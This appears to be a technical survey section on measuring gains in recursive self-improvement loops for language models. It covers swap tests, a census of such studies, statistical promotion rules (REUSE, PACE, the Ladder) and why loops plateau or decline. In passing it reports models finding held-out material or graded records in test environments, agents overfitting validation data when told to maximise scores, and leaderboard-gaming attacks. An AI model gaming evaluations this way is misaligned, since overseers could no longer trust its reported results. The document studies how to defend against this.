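Checking whether a gain is repeatable requires running the whole loop again. Testing one final model with several random seeds measures only the noise in the test, whereas a new run can propose different changes and accept different candidates. Suppose five runs gain 9, 1, 0, 0 and 0 points. The average gain is 2, but three of the five runs gain nothing, so the researchers should say whether they are estimating the average gain or the chance of any gain. If they had done only the first run, they would have reported a gain of 9 points. Chen and colleagues report that in MedForge-RSI, a loop for detecting manipulated medical images, the best result from a single run often failed to recur with other seeds.

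### Why one run cannot show a better improver

In the coding loop, the model writes the programs it later trains on. Each round therefore changes both the model and part of the procedure that improves it. If the model gains more in the fourth round than in the first, the procedure may have become better, or the model may have become easier to improve.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states of a system, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average from state A and 0.8 from state B. A run that applies its early improver to A and its later improver to B records a gain of 0.1 and then one of 0.8. The improver seems to have become eight times as effective, although swapping the two improvers would not change either gain. The run would record the same gains if the later improver really were eight times as effective from either state.

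| Pairing | Does the run include it? | Gain if only the state matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early improver, state A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Early improver, state B | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Later improver, state A | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Later improver, state B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two explanations agree on both pairings that the run includes and disagree on both that it leaves out.

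The general result concerns g(s, I), the expected audited gain when improver I works on state s with a fixed budget. Here s means everything in the system except the improver. A later improver is better at state s if g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_early). If the state fully determines which improver the loop uses, so that I = φ(s) for some function φ, then every observation comes from a pair (s, φ(s)). A second process, in which any improver applied to s does what φ(s) does there, would generate the same data because it matches the first process on every pair that a run can reach. But the choice of improver has no effect in the second process, so the data cannot identify the difference between improvers. More runs of the same kind do not help, whatever their starting points.

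The proof assumes that the improver can be separated from the rest of the system and that the state determines the improver exactly. Random updates can break the second assumption by giving two runs the same state but different improvers. Chen and colleagues argue that a loop nearly meets this assumption if it edits its improver only through its own accepted changes.

Shrinking gains are equally ambiguous. The ECG loop's improver may have become better while the model ran out of things to learn from that kind of data. In the 2024 experiments, the same fine-tuning procedure raised LLaMA-2-7B's GSM8K score by 12.3 points but raised LLaMA3-8B's, which started 25 points higher, by only 2.7. Each model also wrote its own training answers, so the improvers were not identical even in this comparison.

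A swap test supplies the missing pairings. Researchers give identical copies of one starting system to an earlier and a later improver, allow both the same budget, and audit the two results. Using two starting systems with equal scores is not enough, because different systems can have the same score, as A and B do at zero.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* describes a system that can change its training data, harness and weights. One agent decides the order of these changes and rewrites how the system proposes them. Another agent revises the first one's scheduling policy once a series of changes is complete. A single model fills all these roles, so no stronger model supplies the improvements. Chen and colleagues report a swap test in which the original and updated improvers worked on separate copies of a released system, with equal budgets and sealed data. The updated improver gained 7.2 points and the original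 gained 4.9. Both started from the same system, so the starting system cannot explain the 2.3-point difference.

That result holds for one starting system, and a different improver may be better for another. The 2024 study offers an example if its training procedures count as improvers. Preference training beat fine-tuning in all eight combinations of model and benchmark where the first model got more than half of its sampled answers right, and lost in the four where the first model got fewer than half right. A swap test from a single starting system would have missed this, which is why Chen and colleagues recommend either limiting the claim to one starting system or averaging over a specified set of them.

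Other swap tests have had mixed results. STOP, an early system that rewrites its own improvement program, produced an improver that helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² compared an agent discovered by its loop with a human-designed one, using three runs each. They scored 0.780 and 0.782, and its developers called the result inconclusive.

Researchers more often run the entire loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. This shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile. In the first round of the ECG loop, freezing the rules for editing recordings lowered the external average from 43.22 to 39.29. Over several rounds, though, the two runs produce different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that a later improver beats an earlier one when both start from the same state.

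A swap test with equal budgets also doesn't count the resources used to produce the later improver. For this reason, Pu and colleagues, who call for similar paired comparisons, want researchers to account for total resource use separately. An improver that gains two more points may not be worth using if developing it took more compute than all the rounds it will ever run.

Showing that improvement compounds takes a series of swap tests, which compare successive improvers from the same starting systems. If each new improver beats its predecessor by one point, the improver is getting better at a steady rate. For improvement to compound, those margins would have to grow, say from one point to two and then three. A few rounds of accelerating benchmark scores can't show this, for the same reason that one run can't show that an improver is better.

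### How often studies supply the evidence

Chen and colleagues searched arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract. They found 173 papers submitted up to 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. Excluding surveys, theory and papers that did not run a loop of their own left 114 studies. The counts below cover the 90 that call their own loop recursive self-improvement.

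| Claim | Studies considered | Studies that report the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | all 90 | 54 (60%) evaluate on tasks unused for selection |
| Accumulation | 45 that claim it | 27 (60%) audit across rounds or checkpoints |
| Repeatability | all 90 | 20 (22%) audit two or more complete runs |
| Improver gain | 26 that claim it | 4 (15%) run a swap test with matched budgets |
| Compounding | not measured | not measured |

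In 66 of the 90 studies, the researchers ran the loop once or did not say how many times they ran it. The figure for repeatability is low partly because rerunning a loop may mean training many models again. Only 33 of the 90 studies used a comparator with a matched budget.

Cost explains less of the shortage of swap tests, because most of the 26 studies that claim a better improver ran a related experiment that tested something else. In all, 23 report some related comparison, and the proposed method won in 22 of those. Four of the 23 ran swap tests with matched budgets, and three compared improvers from the same start without stating that the budgets matched. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator or testing against a different method.

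The percentages are less reliable than they look, because an AI assistant did much of the classification and got about one in five answers wrong. That estimate comes from the random sample of 30 studies, which a person also classified without seeing the assistant's answers. A third reader, who didn't know which answers were the assistant's, settled the 177 disagreements and agreed with the person on 174.

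Those errors often made the studies look better than they were. The share with audited reruns drops from 22% in the full census to 14% in the sample, and the share with separate evaluation tasks drops from 60% to 45%. The sample is too small to give precise percentages, but the finding that separate evaluation tasks are more common than audited reruns is more reliable. Of the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible, ten had separate evaluation tasks but no audited reruns, and two had the reverse. Chen and colleagues revised the classification rules after the check and applied them to every study, but no person has reviewed most of the individual results.

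The count of swap tests is more reliable, because a separate coder, who had not seen the earlier classifications, examined every study that claimed a better improver. The two sets of classifications agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. But with only 26 studies, the 15% figure is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 6% to 34%.

The search also missed loops that go by other names. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues examined 20 established self-improvement works, 18 of which the search had not found. Eight of the 20 claimed a better improver, and only STOP ran a swap test with matched budgets.

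## Deciding whether to accept a change

The simplest promotion rule accepts a candidate whenever its development score is higher than the current system's. This rule accepts changes even when no candidate is better. Suppose a loop tests its initial model and then 99 candidates, and all 100 have the same true score. Their development scores still differ because of measurement error, and the rule accepts every candidate whose score is the highest so far.

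If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the i-th score is the highest of the first i with probability 1/i. The initial model has the first score, so the expected number of accepted candidates is

1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The loop ends up with the highest of the 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that score is on average 2.51σ above the true score. The initial model's score is on average correct, so the measured gain averages 2.51σ, while an audit on unused tasks would show an average gain of zero. Chen and colleagues call this the null-loop benchmark and expect an average of 2.9 acceptances from 25 useless candidates and 6.5 from 1,000. The false gain depends on the total number of candidates scored, so eight candidates in each of 12 rounds inflate the score as much as one candidate in each of 96.

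Suppose the test has 500 tasks and every model's true success rate is 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points, so the apparent gain is about 5.5 points. A developer would typically accept four changes and see the score climb from around 60% to around 65.5%, even though none of the changes helped.

Candidates are usually tested on the same tasks, and similar models tend to fail the same ones, so their errors are correlated. If any two of the 100 models disagree on only 10% of the tasks, and all pairs are equally correlated, the expected gain falls from 5.5 points to about 2.5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the rule accepts nothing. A developer can measure the effect in a particular loop by running a null control, which is the same loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that cannot help.

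*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the simple rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate language model proposed edits to each model's prompt, and the loop kept any edit that raised the score on 40 mathematics problems. The models chose their answers partly at random, and no large improvement was available. The loop accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to raise accuracy on 120 other problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. Each model had only three runs, and testing on only 120 problems may have misclassified some edits.

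These loops accepted many more changes than the null-loop result would suggest. Retesting the current system in every round may explain the difference. In the null loop, a lucky score stays on record, so later candidates are less likely to beat it. If a loop retests the current system each round, an equally good candidate scores higher nearly half the time.

### Three sources of false promotion

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of false promotion: selection within a round, repeated testing, and adaptation to the test set.

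Picking the best of several candidates in a round favours those with lucky scores. If a loop tests eight useless candidates independently, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 34%. False promotions also accumulate over time, and a loop that tests one useless candidate per round at the same 5% level promotes about ten of them in 200 rounds.

Both problems would arise even with new tasks in every round, and standard statistical methods can handle them. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. With eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, there are 1,600 tests, so each candidate must reach a significance level of 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. The chance of any false promotion in the run is then at most 5%, if nobody used the test tasks to design the candidates.

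That condition fails when an improver uses earlier results to design new candidates and the loop tests them on the same tasks. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case, an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. An entrant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, sees the score of each, keeps the lists that got at least half the answers right, and submits their majority vote.

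With 400 random lists and 4,000 questions, the majority vote would score roughly 57% on those questions, but 50% on any others. A list written without feedback would have far less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring 57%, so the vote easily passes a test with a Bonferroni correction for 401 submissions. The correction accounts for the number of submissions, but not for the fact that the last one was based on feedback from the other 400.

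An improver can do something similar without intending to cheat. For example, it may read which benchmark tasks the current agent failed and add instructions that happen to suit those tasks. Splitting the same data differently doesn't solve the problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap, two common ways of resampling data, would have prevented the overfitting in its experiment, because the same data would still be used both to choose the model and to check it.

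### How REUSE controls false promotions

REUSE, the promotion rule that Sun and colleagues propose, lets a loop use one test set for a whole run. Developers draw the test tasks at random before the run and hide them from the improver, which works with separate development data. In each round, the improver proposes up to K candidates, then learns only which one, if any, replaced the current system. It does not see the candidates' scores or which tasks they failed.

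REUSE decides whether to promote a candidate by running it and the current system on the same tasks and counting only the tasks that one passes and the other fails. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 2,000 tasks, and the candidate wins 120 and loses 80, for a measured gain of 2 percentage points. If the candidate were no better, its chance of winning each disagreement would be at most one half, and its chance of winning 120 or more would be at most about 0.003. This is the p-value from a paired sign test.

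REUSE then turns adaptation into ordinary multiple testing with many more tests. Once the development data, the initial system and the improver's random choices are fixed, the next candidates depend only on the earlier promotion decisions. In principle, someone could therefore list every possible sequence of decisions and the resulting candidates without looking at the test tasks. Every comparison on that list involves two systems chosen independently of the test set, so the sign test is valid for each. The run follows only one of these sequences, but REUSE corrects for all of them.

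Before round t, with p promotions so far, the number of possible decision histories is

C(t − 1, p) × K^p.

Here C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds had a promotion, and K^p is the number of ways to choose the promoted candidates. REUSE divides the total permitted error α among the comparisons. Each comparison at that point receives

δ = α × w × v / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. The extra factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The weights w add up to 1 over all rounds, and the weights v add up to 1 over all possible numbers of promotions. The total error therefore never exceeds α, however long the loop runs. By default, half of δ goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

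With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a true improvement. This is stronger than a guarantee that 95% of promotions are true improvements, which would allow a false promotion in most long runs.

The guarantee makes small gains hard to detect. If d is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree and n is the number of test tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

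√[2d × ln(2/δ) / n].

The table below uses α = 0.05, eight candidates per round and 10% disagreement.

| Point in the run | Possible comparisons at that point | Error share δ | Minimum gain with 2,000 tasks | Minimum gain with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8 | 0.0016 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Round 10, after two promotions | 18,432 | 0.000000002 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |

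The candidate with 120 wins and 80 losses would fail even in round 1, where the sign test requires a p-value below about 0.0008. If a candidate and the current system get different results on 10% of a 500-task benchmark, the test counts only those 50 tasks. By round 10, after two promotions, the candidate would have to win at least 46 of them to be accepted.

Some growth in the threshold is unavoidable, because promotion decisions also reveal information. Sun and colleagues construct an improver that submits candidates with a small real gain and a harmless quirk. Each promotion reveals a quirk that the test set happens to favour. The improver then combines the favoured quirks in a candidate with no real gain. They prove that if a rule's threshold rises too slowly, for a class of such rules, this attack almost always succeeds given a large enough test set and enough promotions. The proof uses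 graded scores, so it does not cover every pass-or-fail rule.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset of forest measurements. The task is to predict whether an area has a particular type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program, such as a different learning rate or choice of input columns. The loop fitted each program on 50,000 training examples and used 2,000 or 10,000 test examples to decide which programs to promote. Sun and colleagues did 30 runs with each test set size. Another 50,000 examples, withheld from every method, served as the audit.

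Five of the seven rules compared with REUSE promote the candidate with the largest positive gain on the test set. Of these, "best of eight" and the SICA-style rule always edit the current system, but the SICA-style rule also shows the improver earlier high-scoring versions. The DGM-style, elite and niche-elite rules choose which earlier version to edit next in ways that imitate existing systems. The other two rules require each candidate to pass a paired test, at the 5% level for the PACE-style rule and at 0.05/1,600 for the Bonferroni-style rule. Each table cell gives the result with 2,000 test examples and then with 10,000.

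| Rule | True gain (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Overstatement of final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 7.04 / 7.19 | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 of 390 / 71 of 426 | 0.43 / 0.15 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 / 6.56 | 12.3 / 12.5 | 72 of 370 / 62 of 376 | 0.34 / 0.14 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 / 4.03 | 6.4 / 7.2 | 34 of 193 / 18 of 217 | 0.06 / 0.01 |
| Elite | 6.72 / 6.85 | 14.3 / 13.7 | 89 of 429 / 59 of 410 | 0.47 / 0.16 |
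| Niche-elite | 6.46 / 6.37 | 12.3 / 12.4 | 71 of 370 / 44 of 373 | 0.40 / 0.13 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 / 7.23 | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 of 193 / 3 of 243 | 0.31 / 0.10 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 / 6.90 | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 of 38 / 0 of 194 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| REUSE | 7.02 / 7.19 | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 of 97 / 0 of 177 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

On this task, the elite rule had the highest share of false promotions, 20.7% with 2,000 examples, while REUSE had none. However, best of eight ended with practically the same true gain as REUSE, because most of its false promotions did little damage and later changes made up for them.

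With five times as many test examples, best of eight overstated its final gain by much less but made nearly as many false promotions, so a better rule was still needed.

The Bonferroni-style rule also made no false promotions, although it does not correct for adaptation, so the experiment doesn't show that adaptation caused false promotions that a simpler correction would have missed. The evidence for that danger comes from the proofs and the deliberate attacks.

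REUSE's lead over the Bonferroni-style rule with 2,000 examples probably comes more from a preliminary screen than from the way it divides the error. REUSE first improves a draft on 20,000 development examples and submits it for testing only when the gain there is statistically clear. In a follow-up with ten new runs, REUSE used the test set about four times per run, so it had far fewer comparisons to correct for. The other rules showed development scores to the improver but did not require a clear development gain before using the test set.

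Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested a candidate in every round. It made no false promotions but accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule. To keep the guarantee and still make steady progress, a loop therefore needs enough development data to filter candidates before the formal test.

One experiment weakened the screen to check whether the formal test was necessary. It cut the development set to 500 examples and let through any draft with a positive gain. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine useless submissions and accepted 47 true improvements. Without the formal test, the loop made six false promotions, though its final performance was similar. The experiment shows that the test works when the screen is weak, but it did not measure how much the test adds when the screen is strong.

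REUSE also keeps a lower bound on the total gain but doesn't show this bound to the improver. The better of its two methods compares the final system directly with the initial one. With 2,000 examples, the bound from this method averaged 3.1 points, while the audited gain averaged 7.0. With 10,000 examples, the bound averaged 5.3 and the audited gain 7.2. If the assumptions hold, a developer could report such a bound from the reused test set without an additional audit.

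### What the guarantee assumes

The test tasks must be an independent random sample from the tasks that matter. Covertype meets this condition easily because Sun and colleagues drew all their examples from one large dataset. A coding benchmark often has many tasks from the same few repositories, and these related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the benchmark covers only Python, the guarantee applies at best to Python tasks. The initial model must also be independent of the test set, which is doubtful for a public benchmark because the model may have been trained on it.

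The improver must get information about the test set only through the promotion decisions. Log files and error messages can reveal test results, as can a researcher who reads the scores and then changes the improver's instructions. Starting another run on the same test set after seeing the first run's results also breaks this condition, unless the error budget covers both runs. Such leaks are a realistic risk, since models sometimes found held-out material or graded records in the automatically built environments that Wang and colleagues tested.

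Even if both conditions hold, REUSE shows only that the candidate would score higher on more tasks of the same kind with the same evaluator. It cannot correct a systematic error in that evaluator. The evidence comes from one narrow machine-learning task, with a limited set of possible changes and plentiful labelled data. Sun and colleagues leave coding agents and model training to future work. A single task there can take hours, so running thousands of test tasks may be impractical.

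### Leaderboards, sequential tests and sealed audits

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, limits what entrants can learn from their scores. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. An entrant therefore learns nothing from small fluctuations, and the number of possible score histories stays limited.

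With k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error of the Ladder's best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). When the leaderboard publishes every score, the random-list attack produces an error proportional to √(k/n). In a simulation of the attack with 4,000 labels, the standard leaderboard's score was heavily biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed within the range expected from chance.

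The practical version of the Ladder sets its margin at one standard error of the paired difference. A candidate with no real improvement beats that margin about 15% of the time, so the Ladder would be a weak test for promoting candidates. Its purpose is to keep the displayed best score accurate, whereas REUSE checks whether each change is an improvement. The Ladder may also fail if one entrant uses many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A self-improvement loop could have the same problem if it runs parallel searches that each have their own Ladder and share their findings.

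Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter version that tells an AI research agent only whether each model beat the previous best. With 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 submissions, the first accepted model's score is within 2.4 points of its true score, and the seventh's is within 4.7. These bounds hold for all the accepted models together with 95% confidence. Agents given this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. This suggests that REUSE's decision-only feedback may not hurt performance much, at least in ordinary machine-learning research.

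PACE stops each test as soon as the evidence is clear, to save evaluations. It uses a betting game on the tasks where the candidate and current system get different results, starting with a balance of 1. Each win for the candidate multiplies the balance by 1.5, and each loss halves it. PACE promotes the candidate if the balance reaches 20. Eight wins in a row at the start are enough. If the candidate is no better, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the expected balance never rises above 1. The chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, even though the loop checks it after every task.

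ZayxShawn tested PACE by planting a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a large, known improvement. With the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, PACE removed the instruction in all five runs and accepted no other edits. The simple higher-score rule accepted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, a paired test with a fixed number of tasks accepted the same edits, so PACE's advantage here was mainly that it needed fewer evaluations. When the planted instruction did less harm, PACE recovered 14 of the 18 points available, while the simple rule recovered all 18 but also accepted some harmful edits.

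PACE's fixed bet of 0.5 also makes it miss some real improvements. A candidate's balance tends to grow only if it wins more than about 63% of disagreements, because a loss shrinks the balance by a larger factor than a win grows it. A candidate that wins 60% is better than the current system, but its balance tends to shrink, and testing it on more tasks does not help unless the bet is smaller.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so it allows up to about five false promotions on average among 99 useless candidates. That is slightly more than the 4.2 in the null-loop result, though PACE made far fewer in the experiments. PACE's proof does not cover candidates that the improver adapted to earlier results on the same tasks. The PACE-style rule in the Covertype experiment used a fixed number of examples, so that experiment did not test the betting method.

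A global error budget limits the chance of any false promotion in a run. Sun and colleagues cite SGM, a 2025 system that divides one error budget across all its tests, as the Bonferroni-style rule does. Dividing the budget this way accounts for selection within a round and repeated testing, but it assumes that the candidates do not depend on the test data. REUSE adds the possible decision histories to the budget.

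Sealed audits keep the test tasks and scores away from the improver. An audit that runs once, after all choices are final, avoids adaptation to the test, but it doesn't show which earlier promotions were false. If the loop uses the sealed test to approve each promotion, the decisions gradually reveal information about the test, and the error budget has to account for this. Using new tasks for every decision would also avoid adaptation, if the developer can obtain enough of them.

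### How much test reuse distorts results in practice

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that reusing test data appears to invalidate the statistical guarantees of a held-out test. Yet researchers have reused some benchmarks for years with less damage than is theoretically possible. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes two of the main studies. Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new data and found that they ranked in nearly the same order as on ImageNet, a heavily reused collection of labelled images. Roelofs and colleagues found that rankings on the public leaderboards of Kaggle, a competition platform, were a good guide to rankings on private test data.

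*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for good training settings and found no overtuning, or overfitting to the validation score, in about 60% of runs. Repeated cross-validation reduced overtuning considerably compared with a single held-out set.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that the overfitting is mild because successful strategies can often be described briefly, which leaves little room for details that only suit one test set. A researcher may try hundreds of ideas, but the strategy that works often consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. To test this explanation, they had one AI agent develop a model using validation scores and then summarised its strategy in a short prompt. New agents received only the prompt and the training data. In one language-modelling task, 16 tokens (short pieces of text) were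 enough to reproduce the original performance, but eight were not.

A loop can make many false promotions even when its final score is only mildly overfitted. In the Covertype experiment with 2,000 test examples, best of eight overstated its final gain of about 7 points by only 0.43 points, yet 19% of its promotions were false. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies compare models that may differ by several points, while a loop often must judge changes worth a fraction of a point. If only the final system matters, a simple rule with a large test set and a final audit may be good enough. Stricter tests matter more when developers want to know which changes worked, or when each unnecessary change adds cost or risk.

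Human competitors also make fewer attempts and optimise the score less directly than an automated loop can. The Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt examined had 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, or about nine per team, while a single Covertype run could test up to 1,600 candidates. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents overfitted substantially. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their held-out result.

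Those gains disappeared when new agents tried to reproduce them from short prompts. The test identified all the overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. A developer could use the same method before accepting a large gain by giving a new agent a short description of the change, but no access to the validation data, and checking whether the agent reproduces the gain.

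## Deciding when to stop

If a loop accepts only true improvements, running it too long wastes compute but doesn't make the model worse. In many training loops, however, each round's model automatically replaces the previous one, so the loop can finish with a worse model than it had halfway through.

### Rise, plateau and decline

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems from the MATH collection. They then tested the models from five rounds on 500 held-out problems, sampling eight solutions per problem from each model.

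| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4. The paper dates the decline from round 9, but accuracy had already fallen 4.7 points by round 8. By round 15, pass@8 was almost 20 points below its peak, which means the model had become unable to solve many problems even with eight attempts, not just less reliable at solving them.

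Wang and colleagues first describe this run as R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them. Their later tables label the same run a plain loop and list a separate R-Zero run, which peaked in round 9. They tested six methods on this model, and with each one accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. Accuracy peaked between rounds 4 and 9, and by round 15 it was 4.4 to 14.1 points below its peak. The plain loop showed a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B, which peaked in round 5, and on short programming problems, where Qwen3-4B peaked in round 6.

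Experiments with fewer rounds may end before the decline. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 for three rounds on medical exam questions (MedQA) and, separately, school mathematics (GSM8K). With STaR, which here generates one answer per question and trains on the correct ones, average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.3% and then 65.1%, before falling to 64.8%. With ReST-EM, the method of *Beyond Human Data*, accuracy rose through the last round (67.2%, 69.0%, 69.7%). ReST-EM sampled ten answers per question, so it had about eight times as much training data. Both methods retrained the original model in every round instead of continuing from the last one, which should slow any build-up of damage.

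The timing of the decline also depends on which score a developer watches. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with IRPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Over three rounds, its GSM8K accuracy barely changed, at 91.4%, 92.0% and 91.9%, while its accuracy on the medical questions, which were not part of this training, fell from 52.6% to 48.4% and then 41.3%.

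### The closing gap between generating and checking

A model can often recognise a correct answer more reliably than it can produce one. The generation-verification gap measures this advantage as the accuracy of the answers the model accepts after checking them, minus the accuracy of all its answers. A loop that uses the model's own judgment to filter training data depends on this gap.

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, and its check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are then 75% correct, 25 points better than the model's answers overall, and training on them can help. Once the model reaches 75% accuracy, the remaining errors are disproportionately those that the check failed to catch. If the check now accepts 90% of both correct and wrong answers, the accepted answers are 75% correct, the same as the model's answers overall,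 so filtering no longer improves the data.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, measured this narrowing in a loop with three small models. The models answered each question in turn, and the last model, which had seen the other answers, provided the reference for training. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, while the average gap shrank by 26% to 40%. The gains tended to level off as training continued. The shrinking gap is a plausible reason, but the study did not test it separately from other causes.

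A closed gap explains why accuracy levels off better than it explains why accuracy falls. For accuracy to fall, the check must start to select wrong answers over correct ones, or training on unfiltered answers must harm the model in some other way. The gap can't fully explain the 15-round run above, because that loop compared answers with stored reference answers instead of relying on the model's own judgment.

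### Denoising and forgetting

Training a model on its own output can also remove errors, which helps explain why the early rounds work. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyse this in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* using linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The first model learns its weights from noisy labels. Each later model learns to reproduce the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs. Every round has more weights than examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the procedure picks the set whose weights are smallest overall.

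Each round keeps only the part of the previous weights that lies in directions covered by its own inputs. With twice as many weights as examples, the inputs cover half of all directions. The noise from the first round is spread over all directions, so each round removes about half of it. The signal survives much better if it lies in a direction where the inputs vary strongly, because almost any sample of inputs covers that direction. The signal still shrinks slightly every round, and later rounds can't restore it because only the first model used real labels.

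Let τ be the number of weights divided by the number of examples, minus 1. Let s be the variance of the inputs in the signal's direction, compared with 1 in every other direction, and r² the squared size of the true weights. After t rounds of self-training, the error from forgetting is

r² × s × [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]².

The error from noise falls by a factor of 1 + τ each round, apart from a small amount that each new sample of inputs adds. The total prediction error is the sum of the two. With τ = 1, s = 25, r² = 1 and a noise variance of 4 in the original labels, the formulas give:

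| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgetting | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 0.11 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total follows a U-shaped curve with its minimum at three rounds. If the loop never stopped, the model would forget everything, and its error would approach 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

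The U-shaped curve doesn't appear in every setting. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, so there is no U. If there are at least as many examples as weights, self-training changes nothing. Language-model loops are also nonlinear, and many use tests or reference answers that bring in outside information every round. The theorem therefore shows one way self-training can first help and then hurt, but it can't be used to predict the best round for a language model. For linear regression, Wu and colleagues also give a criterion that finds the stopping point by estimating the error from the data.

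### Loss of entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, and is zero if the model always gives the same output. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on all its answers, right or wrong, and repeated this for five rounds. The average per-token entropy of its answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) over four rounds, a drop of 60%.

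Training on one's own answers does not have to reduce entropy. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 60% and B with 40%. Samples of A are more common, but each sample of B changes the model more, because the model considered B less likely. In the usual parameterisation, the two pushes are proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.6, so they cancel on average. In general, if y is an exact sample from the model's distribution p, the expected gradient is

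E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The standard loop breaks this balance in two ways. It samples one answer per question but trains on it twice, which pulls the model towards that answer rather than towards its whole distribution. It also uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always picks it, and the alternatives never reach the training data. The sampler had only one token to pick from in 73% of cases at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the effect reinforces itself.

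Sumit and colleagues removed each cause in turn. The standard loop kept 79.5% of its entropy per round, compared with 85.6% without truncation and 94.4% with a single pass over the answers. With both changes, entropy barely changed, from 0.292 nats in the first round to 0.296 four rounds later, though they ran this version only once.

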